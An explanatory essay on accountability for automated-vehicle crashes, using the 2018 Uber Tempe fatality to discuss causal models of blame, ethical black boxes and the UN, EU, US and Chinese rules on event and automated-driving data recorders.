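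The car did not record how Uber managed its testing, so the NTSB relied on documents and interviews. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Its managers could check footage of their drivers but seldom did unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched the footage of Vasquez before the crash.

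The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight, and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

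### Who was held to account

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. The terms are secret. The NTSB did not publish its findings until late 2019, so the settlement could not have been based on them. Because of the settlement, no court decided the family's claim or whether Uber had been negligent.

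Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of the conflict of interest, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a letter of 4 March 2019, Yavapai's county attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She also wrote that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would have seen. Her finding on Uber removed the conflict, so she sent the case back to Maricopa.

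Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Her lawyers denied that she had been watching television. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging program on a second phone, on her knee, Newsday (2023) reported. If so, Uber's messages were part of the distraction. The camera angle did not show whether the lawyers were right, and because she pleaded guilty, no trial would settle the question.

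Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone can reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road throughout, and Herzberg was in plain view for at least 5.6 seconds. The better defence of Vasquez is that Uber had her do alone a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and rarely checked on her.

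Within months of the crash, Kacianka and Pretschner (2018) observed in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* that it was easiest to prove what the safety driver did, and much harder to establish what Uber did or what it knew and when. The criminal case followed the same pattern, ending in a conviction for the safety driver, who was on camera. Critics of automation in aviation would recognise this outcome. Polk gave no reasons for her decision, so we cannot know whether better evidence about Uber would have changed it. Uber did face other consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and in 2020 the company announced the sale of its self-driving unit.

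### Drawing the causes before a crash

Uber had not designed its logs to help establish who would be accountable for a death. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) uses the crash to show how a designer could do this. The designer would diagram the possible causes of a crash in advance, check that the diagram traces them back to a person or company, and use it to decide what to log.

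The drawing is a structural causal model, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The model takes the values of its outside variables as given and uses a function to calculate each inside variable from the others. Once the outside values are known, the functions determine all the inside values. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Leaving an arrow out is a strong claim, because it means one variable has no direct influence on the other.

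A model like this still needs a definition of "cause". Under the usual legal test, a defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened but for that conduct. Kacianka and Pretschner give an example in which Alice is texting at the wheel, Bob runs a red light, and their cars collide. Suppose that either mistake alone would have been enough for the crash to happen. Then removing just one of them would not have prevented it, so under this test neither Alice nor Bob caused the crash.

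Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, proposed a definition that avoids this result. In the version that Kacianka and Pretschner use, something is a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the supposed cause would have prevented the outcome, with some set of other variables (possibly none) held at the values they actually had.
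3. No smaller part of the supposed cause passes the same test.

Kacianka and Pretschner don't work through the example, but it takes only a few steps. Alice's texting alone fails the second condition because changing it would not prevent the crash, and Bob's conduct alone fails for the same reason. Changing both would prevent the crash, and neither change can be dropped. The cause is therefore the two mistakes together, and each driver is responsible for part of it. If the crash had needed both mistakes, the function would be different and the but-for test would have worked.

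Holding other variables fixed matters when one event causes harm that another would otherwise have caused. Suppose that Alice, still texting, hits a cyclist whom Bob's car would otherwise have hit a second later. Under the but-for test, Alice's texting isn't a cause, since the cyclist would have been hurt anyway. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, an investigator can hold fixed the fact that Bob's car never touched the cyclist. The cyclist is then unhurt if Alice isn't texting, so her texting is a cause. No comparable argument makes Bob's driving a cause. To reach this answer, the investigator has to know whose car arrived first, which could require two logs with accurate clocks.

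### Three designs for the car

Kacianka and Pretschner suggest four design steps, which they present as a product of experience and not as a proven method:

1. Choose the event that somebody should have to answer for.
2. List the people and companies who could answer for it.
3. Choose a definition of accountability.
4. Check whether the causal model contains the pattern that the definition requires, and change the design if it doesn't.

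In the Tempe crash, the event is a collision with a pedestrian, and the candidates for accountability are Uber, Volvo and the safety driver. The software and the brake are excluded because they are not legal persons. Kacianka and Pretschner use the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's definition of accountability, in which an agent must explain its decisions to someone who can punish it for refusing. In a causal model, this requires a chain from the agent, through a mechanism such as the steering, to the outcome. Bovens's definition produces the same chain, but Kacianka and Pretschner read it as requiring regular reports, which seem unnecessary for something as rare as a crash.

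Under another definition, from psychology, people are accountable if they believe that someone may check on them. Speed cameras work this way, and the approach needs very little data. Uber's inward-facing camera could have had this effect on its drivers if its managers had looked at the footage more often.

The model is deliberately simple, with every variable either true or false. The car hits the pedestrian unless Uber's software, Volvo's emergency brake or, in some designs, the driver makes it take evasive action.

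| Design | What can trigger evasive action | Who could answer for a collision | What the car needs to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human can override the machine | Software, brake or driver | Uber and the driver | Software commands, brake status, the driver's actions and attention |
| The machine can override the human | Software or brake, with the driver's request passing through the software | Uber, and the driver if the software obeys | All of the above, plus whether the software accepted the driver's request |
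| The human has no influence | Software or brake | Uber | Software commands and brake status |

Vasquez, the driver, could override the Tempe car's software at any time by steering or braking. In the model, a collision occurs if the software, the brake and the driver all fail to act. It is prevented if either the driver or the software acts instead. Both Uber and the driver are therefore causes, and the model gives no basis for choosing between them. The log has to cover both so that a court can weigh what each did.

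If the machine can override the human, the answer depends on who has the final say. In the simplest version, the car brakes if either the software or the driver signals it to. The outcomes are then the same as with a human override, and it is just as uncertain who is accountable. The two designs differ only if the software can block the driver's braking. A driver whose braking was blocked did not cause the collision by failing to brake, but she could prove this only if the car had logged both her request and the software's decision to block it.

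In the design where the human has no influence, changing the driver's value in the causal model doesn't change the outcome, so she can't be a cause and can't be held accountable. A robotaxi with nobody at the controls comes close to this. Kacianka and Pretschner find the design attractive because it makes clear that only Uber is accountable. They add that companies may prefer the other two designs, because with a human in the loop, the manufacturer isn't clearly accountable for the system's wrong decisions.

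This last design also needs the least data. If a passenger can't affect the driving, nobody needs a camera on her face to explain a crash, which eases the conflict with privacy. The arrows in the model also show where one record can replace another. Uber's choices affect both the software and the emergency brake, so an investigator who wants to isolate the software's effect has to account for the brake. A log of either Uber's choices or the brake's status is enough for that. But someone investigating Uber's decision to disable the brake would still want both.

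### Recording the system's reasons

A rival approach is to have the machine log its reasons as it runs. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the machine's internal status. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) adds the AI's high-level decisions. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), such a recorder would let an investigator "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision", at least for a robot with a separate component for ethical reasoning.

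The draft standard that followed is much more modest. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, wrote it for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's behaviour. The box must hold the name and contact details of a responsible person, which is a good idea for any vehicle. But the fields for sensor readings, motor commands, and a decision and its reason are all optional, so a robot could meet the standard without recording any reasons. Each record also has a checksum that would catch accidental corruption but not deliberate tampering, since anyone who altered a record could recalculate the checksum.

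Researchers have tested the idea on staged accidents. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, had volunteers act out an accident involving a wearable robotic frame. Other volunteers then used interviews and the black box's log to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it happening again. This is a sensible way to develop a procedure, but it can't show how well the procedure would work against a company that expected to be sued.

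The Tempe car already had something close to an ethical black box. Its log of classifications, predicted paths and planned actions recorded the software's reasons, so the NTSB could explain why the software failed. This was possible because Uber's engineers had divided driving into steps with labels that people could read.

In *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) propose also storing an explanation, in words or pictures, with every action. They describe a collision, possibly without witnesses, between an automated car and a human-driven car that are both turning left at a four-way intersection without signals. They argue that if the automated car had stored a justification for its turn and an estimate of the risk, investigators could tell which car was at fault and therefore who should pay.

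They present this as an initial validation of their framework, but the crash is imaginary and no software generated an explanation. They acknowledge that the work is mainly theoretical. The example also makes the investigator's job look too easy. If the stored explanation was that the other car had stopped, that would help explain the turn, but investigators would still need the sensor data to check whether it really had.

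### Software without readable steps

Explanations are hardest to get from end-to-end driving software, in which a single trained neural network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an early example from 2016 that learned to steer from camera images with little training data. If the Tempe car had worked this way, there might have been no classifications or predicted paths to put in the table. A recorder could store the network's internal states, but these are long lists of numbers with no plain meaning.

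Researchers can produce explanations for such a network from the outside. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that most affected its output, and others generate a sentence about what the car is doing. But highlighting a bicycle doesn't show what the network took it for, and a generated sentence can be plausible but wrong. It might say that the car slowed for a pedestrian when the network was responding to brake lights ahead. In a lawsuit, such an explanation could be worse than none.

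Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a backup driver could intervene when the explanations don't match the car's decisions. That seems unrealistic, given that the whole emergency in Tempe lasted 1.2 seconds. Their argument for software that is interpretable by design is more persuasive. For instance, a system that plans by predicting what will happen next could log its predictions. They leave open whether such software would drive less accurately.

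Investigators can also learn a lot without interpreting the neural network. If the car has kept its raw sensor data and the company has kept the exact software version, engineers can replay the crash and change one thing at a time. They might remove the bicycle or brighten the street and see whether the car now brakes. These replays test the second Halpern-Pearl condition. Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash by running newer software on a simulation of it. The new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

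For end-to-end software, the raw inputs and the software version are probably more useful than a written explanation. But replays can mislead, because an edited image may confuse the network in ways that a real street would not. A replay can also show that poor light made the difference without showing whether the fault lay in the training data, the camera or the decision to test at night. Replays also depend on the company keeping old software and letting outsiders run it.

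These difficulties mainly affect claimants who must prove negligence or a design defect. Under strict liability, a court could usually treat the whole network as a single variable that belongs to the company, as Kacianka and Pretschner do with Uber's software in their model.

### Who draws the model

A weakness of causal models is that the answer depends on who draws them, and mistakes are easy to make. Kacianka and Pretschner's model of the Tempe crash, for example, uses one true-or-false variable for Uber. When it is true, Uber's software takes evasive action and Volvo's brake is off. When it is false, the software does nothing, and the brake works if Volvo has enabled it. Neither setting matches the real crash, in which the software failed to act and the brake was off because of Uber.

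To get a collision from these equations, they have to set Volvo's variable to false, as if Volvo had not enabled its brake. Changing that value to true would then prevent the collision, which makes Volvo a cause of Herzberg's death, although elsewhere in the paper they rule Volvo out. Giving Uber two variables, one for whether its software acts and one for whether it leaves the brake on, fixes this. With the facts of Tempe filled in, changing either of Uber's variables or the driver's conduct prevents the collision, but changing Volvo's variable does not. The two drawings therefore differ on whether Volvo is a cause, which readers could easily miss unless they checked the equations.

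The parties to a real crash would have a motive to misstate its causes. After the Tempe crash, the police at first blamed Herzberg for crossing illegally. Volvo said its automatic braking system would have prevented the crash if Uber had left it on. Velodyne, which made the lidar, said its sensor could detect pedestrians but did not decide when to brake. Each company's account directed attention away from its own product. Kacianka and Pretschner's model also leaves out Herzberg, Uber's supervisors and the state of Arizona, who all appear in the NTSB's findings. It leaves out the city too, which had laid a brick pattern on the median that looked like a path to where she crossed. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

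With only true and false, a collision at 9 mph also counts the same as one at 39 mph. Under the model, the emergency brake would make no difference in three of Volvo's 20 simulations, even though it might well have saved Herzberg's life.

Kacianka and Pretschner acknowledge that models can be biased, and they ask who should be allowed to draw them. They recommend discussion and ideally peer review, but they assume that the model in their own example is correct. Their 2018 paper calls for a "dedicated resolution process" for disputes about causes but doesn't describe one. In practice the process would be a lawsuit, with an expert on each side drawing a different model. That would be better than a vague argument about blame, because the experts could identify the arrow or function they disagreed about and test it. If they disagreed about Volvo's brake, for example, somebody other than Volvo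 could repeat the simulation with realistic sensor errors.

A model drawn before any crash would be more trustworthy than one drawn for a trial, since the company could not yet know which version would suit it. A regulator could require companies to file one before testing. But the company would also decide what to log, and anything missing from the model would probably be missing from the data too. If Uber had left work phones out of its model, it would have had no reason to log whether a driver was reading company messages, and without that record the omission would have been hard to challenge.

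An independent investigator is the obvious choice to model the causes of a crash, and the NTSB had the access and expertise to do it at Tempe. But federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil claims for damages, so if Herzberg's family had sued, they would have had to build their own account of the causes from the underlying evidence, much of which came from Uber.

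## What vehicles must record: the UN, European, US and Chinese rules

Uber's test car kept detailed logs because its engineers needed them to develop the software. A car sold to the public is required to keep only the data specified by law, though its maker can choose to keep more. The legal minimum is an engineering specification, and a single number in it, such as how hard an impact must be to start a recording, can determine whether investigators have any recorded data.

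Much of the drafting happens in a UN body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), which works under two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, which covers most of Europe and Japan, a public authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and other members accept the approval. The 1998 Agreement also includes the United States and China. Its members agree on technical rules, then write them into national law in their own way. In the US, that means manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

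### The event data recorder

The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, sets out what an EDR must record if a manufacturer chooses to fit one, as nearly all do. A recording starts when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an airbag goes off. The EDR then saves speed, accelerator and brake readings from the previous five seconds, taken twice a second. A December 2024 amendment extends this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, with compliance originally due in September 2027. The higher rate matters on a motorway because a car doing 100 km/h travels about 14 metres between readings at the old rate and less than three at the new one.

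The UN equivalent for cars and vans is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). The EU published the same regulation in its Official Journal as 2021/1215. The General Safety Regulation, a separate EU law, makes the recorder compulsory in new cars. Regulation 160 uses the same threshold, a change in speed of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, forwards or sideways, and requires the same five seconds of readings before the crash.

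That threshold suits collisions between cars much better than collisions with people. Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a 70 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h. Even if the car carries her along, the impact slows it by only about 1.5 km/h. Hard braking would slow it by roughly another 4 km/h in 150 milliseconds, for a total still under 8 km/h. Regulation 160 partly closes this gap with an extra trigger, the activation of a device that protects pedestrians, such as a bonnet that springs up to cushion the head. A car without such a device doesn't need the trigger, so it could hit Molly, the girl in the ITU's thought experiment, and keep no EDR record of the collision.

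The recorder must have room for at least three events. If an airbag or the pedestrian-protection device deploys, the recorder locks the record of that event so that later events can't overwrite it. It can overwrite records of less serious events, usually starting with the oldest.

Regulation 160 also doesn't require data from a system that the car lacks or that isn't operational at the time. If the system has failed, the EDR must record the failure. But if somebody has disabled it, as Uber disabled Volvo's emergency brake, the EDR may record nothing about it.

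### A file with no date, place or driver

Regulation 160 leaves out the vehicle's identification number, its location, any information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. Its definition of event data also excludes sound and video. The General Safety Regulation goes further and forbids the recorder to store anything that could identify the individual car or its owner.

The exclusions protect people's privacy, since nobody can use the file to trace where and when someone drove. But the file alone can't prove which crash it describes, so investigators have to document which car they took it from and when. The EDR does record how many times the car has been switched on, which helps identify the crash. If the count was 4,212 at the crash and 4,213 when investigators downloaded the data, the crash happened during the previous use of the car. With three events in memory, that count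 may be the only way to tell last week's crash from an old bump in a car park.

Without a location, the file can show that a car was doing 70 km/h but not whether the limit was 50. The lack of a clock also makes the file hard to match with other evidence. In Kacianka and Pretschner's example of the two careless drivers, the answer could depend on whose car arrived first. Two EDRs can't show that, since each counts time only from its own impact. An investigator checking whether the driver was texting also needs a crash time from another source to compare with the phone company's records.

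Most of these gaps are manageable when a police officer records the time, the place and the driver's name at the scene, but those notes would not show whether software was driving.

### Logging who was driving

UN Regulation 157, which WP.29 adopted in 2020, was the first international rule to require a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). It covers automated lane keeping, a feature that drives on motorways and prompts the human to take over when it reaches its limits. The UN's framework for these recorders, quoted in Doherty (2021), calls for data that can "establish the cause of any crash" and identify the status of both the system and the driver. The log that Regulation 157 requires is much better for identifying their status than for establishing the cause of a crash.

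The DSSAD keeps a list of events, each with a date and a time to the nearest second. It records when the system switches on or off, and whether the driver turned it off with a button or by steering, braking or accelerating. It logs every takeover request and the general reason for it, such as a system failure or a driver who has left the seat. It also logs the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, serious failures, any detected collision, and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a stop because nobody has taken over.

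The specification calls for the DSSAD to hold 2,500 entries, which should cover about six months of use at roughly 14 entries a day. When the memory is full, the DSSAD overwrites the oldest entries first. If an injured person's lawyer asks for the log a year later, the entries from the crash may be gone unless somebody copied them in time.

The EU wrote its own rule for vehicles that need no human driver. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers shuttles and delivery vehicles within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Some of these have a driver's seat, but they may switch between human and automated driving only when standing still. This removes the hardest question under Regulation 157, which is who was responsible during a takeover at speed. However, the rule also allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre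 that the system has proposed while the vehicle is stationary. The system remains the driver, but investigators would need to know what the operator saw and approved.

Two voluntary standards describe the data in more detail. Standard 1616.1, from the engineering body IEEE (2023), defines data elements for Levels 3 to 5, identifies who might use them, and describes a way to lock the car's diagnostic port. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (J3197, 2021) is meant to be read alongside the EDR. It notes that with no human driver, the ADS "could be the only witness of a collision event".

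J3197 recommends recording for five seconds before the event and up to 250 milliseconds after it. It claims there is no evidence that a longer record would change the outcome of any crash analysis. The Tempe crash is a fairly clear counterexample, because a five-second record would have missed both the software's first detection of Elaine Herzberg and the start of the safety driver's last glance down.

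Takeovers need even longer records. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that in May 2026 the UK's Department for Transport showed the UN's recorder group an alert sequence from an NTSB investigation. The first alert lasted five seconds and the second eight, before a third told the driver to put hands on the wheel. If a crash came just after the third alert, a five-second record would miss the first alert entirely.

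### UN Regulation 185

In June 2026, WP.29 approved the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. They are UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 Agreement, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, under the 1998 Agreement. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

The UN regulation has not yet taken effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to enter into force in roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. The GTR will take longer. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each country is expected to begin writing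 all or part of the GTR into its own rules, and a country that decides it can't must tell WP.29 why. NHTSA regulates vehicle safety in the US, so nothing in the GTR binds an American manufacturer until NHTSA acts.

Both texts require a DSSAD that keeps two kinds of record. The first is a list of time-stamped events, much as under Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists the main events as the system switching on or off, the vehicle leaving the conditions the system was built for, and fallback responses, which the system makes when it can't continue normally. The second is a time series of readings from around a triggering event, such as a collision. It covers the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors, including the objects the system detected.

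The time series must also include images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. The draft had left blank whether the images were compulsory, but by April 2026 the recorder group had agreed to require them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In May, the working party that prepares these rules for WP.29 adopted amendments making the images mandatory, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) shows that the final June version includes those amendments.

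Seven seconds of recording would have covered the whole Tempe timeline. It would also show whether a car stopped after hitting someone, which is one of the three things that respondents to the ITU's survey expected of it. Because images can be misleadingly dark, as the Tempe video was, an investigator would have to compare them with the rest of the time series before concluding that a pedestrian was impossible to see.

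End-to-end software might never produce a labelled list of objects to save, so images may be most valuable for these systems because engineers can use them to replay the crash. The European Commission brought up such systems with the recorder group in March 2025.

| Rule | What starts a recording | What it holds | Time covered | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 (EDR) | Speed change of 8 km/h in 150 ms, or an airbag | Speed, accelerator, brake, seat belts, airbags | 5 s before; 20 s under the 2024 amendment | Locked if an airbag went off |
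| UN Regulation 160 (EDR) | The same, or a pedestrian protection device | Much the same, without date, place or driver | 5 s before | Three events; locked after an airbag or pedestrian device |
| UN Regulation 157 (DSSAD) | Each listed event, such as a takeover request | Event, reason, date and time | The moment of the event | 2,500 entries, about six months of use |
| UN Regulation 185 (DSSAD) | Listed events; for the time series, a collision or similar trigger | Events, motion, detected objects, images | Images from 7 s before to 7 s after | Months, for the time series |

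The rules also differ on access to the recorded data. Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading the EDR commercially available, and US law treats the data as the property of the car's owner or lessee, so others generally need consent or a court order. Regulation 160 leaves retrieval tools and methods to national law, and Regulation 157 makes access subject to national law. For Regulation 185, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes data that should be readily available through a publicly standardised interface, whether the manufacturer stores it in the vehicle or elsewhere.

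The triggers that start time-series recording are still a weak point for lorries and buses. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that several of the triggers in heavy-vehicle EDRs, including sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers worldwide, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, would rely on a trigger called detected collision, together with either the airbag system or some new independent signal. The independent signal matters because a trigger that depends on the software detecting a collision will not fire if the software fails to detect that the vehicle has hit someone.

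### The safety case and in-service reports

A recorder can show what a car did but not whether its manufacturer had reason to expect it. Regulation 185 relies on two other kinds of record to show that. Its drafters put more weight on these records, and on audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, than on pass-or-fail driving tests.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the manufacturer must submit a safety case containing claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Suppose a company claims its cars detect cyclists at dusk from 60 metres and offers 400 test runs as evidence. If a car then hits a cyclist at dusk, investigators can compare the claim with the time series. If the car detected her at 25 metres, they know which claim to examine and which tests to ask for. The safety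 case therefore partly serves as a causal model drawn up before the crash.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether the system is safe enough. This risk is serious in the US, where NHTSA mostly steps in after vehicles are on the road, and smaller in countries where an authority must approve the vehicle before sale.

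The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, objected from the other side. It argued that American safety standards govern how a vehicle performs, not how a company works internally, and that outside review of a company's processes would remain subjective. This argument has some merit, because a well-written safety case can describe a poor system. But the Alliance also found the main performance requirement too vague to use. The draft GTR requires an ADS to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and there is no agreed way to measure that. If regulators can neither measure performance precisely nor examine the company's reasoning, they have very little basis for judging a system's safety before its first crash.

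The Alliance had a better objection to a provision that an ADS's driving "shall not cause collisions". Its lawyers pointed to blocked sensors, stopping distances and other people's unpredictable behaviour. The word "cause" is also a problem because, on the Halpern-Pearl definition, a car can be one of several causes of a collision even if it drove perfectly well. A literal reading would therefore put blameless cars in breach. A footnote in the draft acknowledges that causation is complex, but the provision keeps its absolute wording.

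Once vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports identifies three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. The periodic reports could reveal a fault that isn't obvious from any single crash, such as a slight tendency to brake late for motorcycles.

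The industry complains that the draft's thresholds would require reports of too many minor crashes. An injury counts if it needs medical attention, which the Alliance says could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. A crash also counts if a vehicle has to be towed away, although a light knock to a sensor can leave an automated car undrivable. The Alliance would prefer the thresholds that NHTSA already uses for crash reports. However, a regulator can set aside trivial reports more easily than it can learn about a serious crash that nobody reported. Consumer Reports wants each report to say whether the system had left its intended conditions, asked a human to intervene or used remote assistance. It also wants the distance driven, because regulators can't interpret a count of 50 crashes unless they know whether the fleet covered one million miles or 100 million.

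### Whether a near miss should start the recorder

Suppose an automated car changes lanes abruptly and a motorcyclist swerves to avoid it, hits a barrier and breaks his leg. The car touches nothing and drives on. If the car saves time-series data only when it collides with something, the best evidence of what happened is lost within seconds.

The European Commission tried to deal with this in 2025. It proposed that the DSSAD should also save data when the time to collision fell below a threshold, even if no crash followed. The Commission's own 2022 regulation defines time to collision as the time left before an impact if nobody changes speed, taking into account the paths of those involved. For one car behind another, the formula is

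TTC = distance between them ÷ difference in their speeds

A car travelling at 20 metres a second, 30 metres behind a lorry doing 10 metres a second, has a time to collision of three seconds.

The argument lasted months, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission presented an analysis of traffic scenarios in September. OICA and CLEPA filed a joint position on the trigger on 31 October, and the Commission put forward a formal definition five days later. SAE sent suggestions on thresholds in late November. On 2 December the Commission submitted two more papers, one of which proposed a version using straight-line distance and predicted movement.

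The industry bodies' wider objection to collecting too much data is understandable. CLEPA warns in *Shaping the standard* (2026) that requiring companies to keep non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. In their paper on lorries, OICA and CLEPA also object that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger when the data must be kept for several months. The same criticism applies to time to collision. A car travelling at 30 km/h, 15 metres behind a stationary queue, has a time to collision of 1.8 seconds but needs only moderate braking to stop. A recorder with a two-second threshold would still save the data.

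The measure can also miss real danger. If one car follows another five metres behind, both at 100 km/h, the time to collision is infinite because their speeds are equal. Yet if the front car stopped dead, the car behind would hit it in under a fifth of a second. Antonsson (2022) argues more generally that time to collision is an ambiguous signal that depends on assumptions about how vehicles will behave. His company promotes a competing measure, which gives him an interest in this conclusion, but the example above supports his point. He also argues that near misses predict crashes well, which is a reason to record them in some form.

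Storage is probably a smaller problem than privacy. If a sensitive trigger fired 20 times a day and saved 14 seconds of images each time, a car would collect under five minutes of footage a day, or about 14 hours over six months. A company could store that much, but the footage would show people crossing roads and sitting in traffic, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with a crash.

The negotiators appear to have postponed the question. The April 2026 guidance uses collisions as its example of a triggering event. The recorder group's notes from March list near misses under a second phase of work, with a request to clarify the concept and what it would add to safety. The group put that phase on its agenda for October 2026. Requiring hard braking or a sharp swerve as well as a short time to collision would remove many of the false alarms, and the recorder would still capture the motorcyclist's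 crash if the car had cut in sharply enough.

### China's recorder and draft traffic law

China's national standard GB 44497-2024 made a DSSAD compulsory for vehicles with automated driving at Level 3 and above. China published the standard in August 2024, and it took effect in January 2026, a year before Regulation 185 could. China's wider national regulation on automated driving is a separate project. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that this regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026).

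A draft traffic law of August 2026 would make the manufacturer liable for what happens while a Level 3 system is driving. This would be simpler for a victim than proving a defect, and it would make the recorder's entry showing whether the system was on crucial evidence. If the system had switched off a second before the crash, the manufacturer could argue that the human was driving again.

The rule would therefore reward a manufacturer whose system hands over control early, even when the human has no realistic chance of avoiding the crash. To expose this, the log has to show when the takeover request came and how the human responded, as well as who was driving at impact. The law also has to give the human reasonable time to respond before responsibility passes to them.

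### One crash in two recorders

A hypothetical crash shows how much the two devices differ. A car is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h with a Level 3 system driving. Twelve seconds before impact, the car reaches roadworks that are not on its map and issues a takeover request. Four seconds before impact, the driver turns the wheel, which switches the system off. She brakes 1.5 seconds before the car hits a stationary lorry at about 62 km/h.

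The EDR covers the last five seconds before the impact. It shows a steady 100 km/h, a movement of the wheel four seconds before the impact, and the brake pedal pressed at 1.5 seconds. This suggests a driver who noticed the lorry late, except that the accelerator reading is zero while the car holds its speed. Under Regulation 160, that reading measures how far the driver presses the pedal, so something other than her foot was keeping the car moving. But ordinary cruise control would leave the same trace, and a driver using it is responsible for watching the road.

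The DSSAD would contain entries like these:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 08:14:05 | System on |
| 08:41:20 | Takeover request, unplanned event |
| 08:41:28 | System off, driver steering |
| 08:41:32 | Collision detected |

Now the investigators know that software drove for 27 minutes, that the driver took eight seconds to respond, and that she had been in control for four seconds when the car hit the lorry. Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop itself, so she responded within the time allowed. The manufacturer would have to explain why its system gave her so little time to avoid the lorry, and she would have to explain why she didn't brake until 2.5 seconds after she steered.

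If the takeover request had come five seconds before impact instead of twelve, the driver would have responded within one second, but the EDR file would be identical. Only the DSSAD record would show whether the driver ignored the warning for eight seconds or reacted almost at once.

| Question | EDR alone | DSSAD under Regulation 157 | DSSAD under Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast was the car going, and when did it slow down? | Yes | No | Yes |
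| Was the system or the human driving? | No | Yes | Yes |
| When did the takeover request come? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the system detect the lorry? | No | No | Probably, from the detected objects |
| Was the lorry visible? | No | No | Partly, from the images |
| Why did the system not slow down earlier? | No | No | Not without the company's software and test records |

Whichever column applies, a court would still have to decide who should pay. It would have to consider whether eight seconds was a reasonable time to respond, and whether the company should have designed the system to slow down as soon as it met unmapped roadworks. There is also a five-second gap between the takeover request, at twelve seconds, and the start of the images, at seven. The log shows that the system was waiting for the driver during that time, but there may be no images of the situation they faced.

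### What the rules leave out

The largest gap concerns cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which don't count as automated but far outnumber the cars that do. Only cars at Levels 3 to 5 must have a DSSAD, so a Level 2 car may have only an EDR, which may not show whether the assistance was on during a crash. The recorder group has been working on a second round of EDR rules that would add data on driver assistance and driver monitoring. It has agreed that EDRs should take ten readings a second instead of two. Manufacturers complained about the burden, and regulators replied that investigators need the detail to reconstruct crashes. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* gives March 2027 as the target for that round and November 2028 for another.

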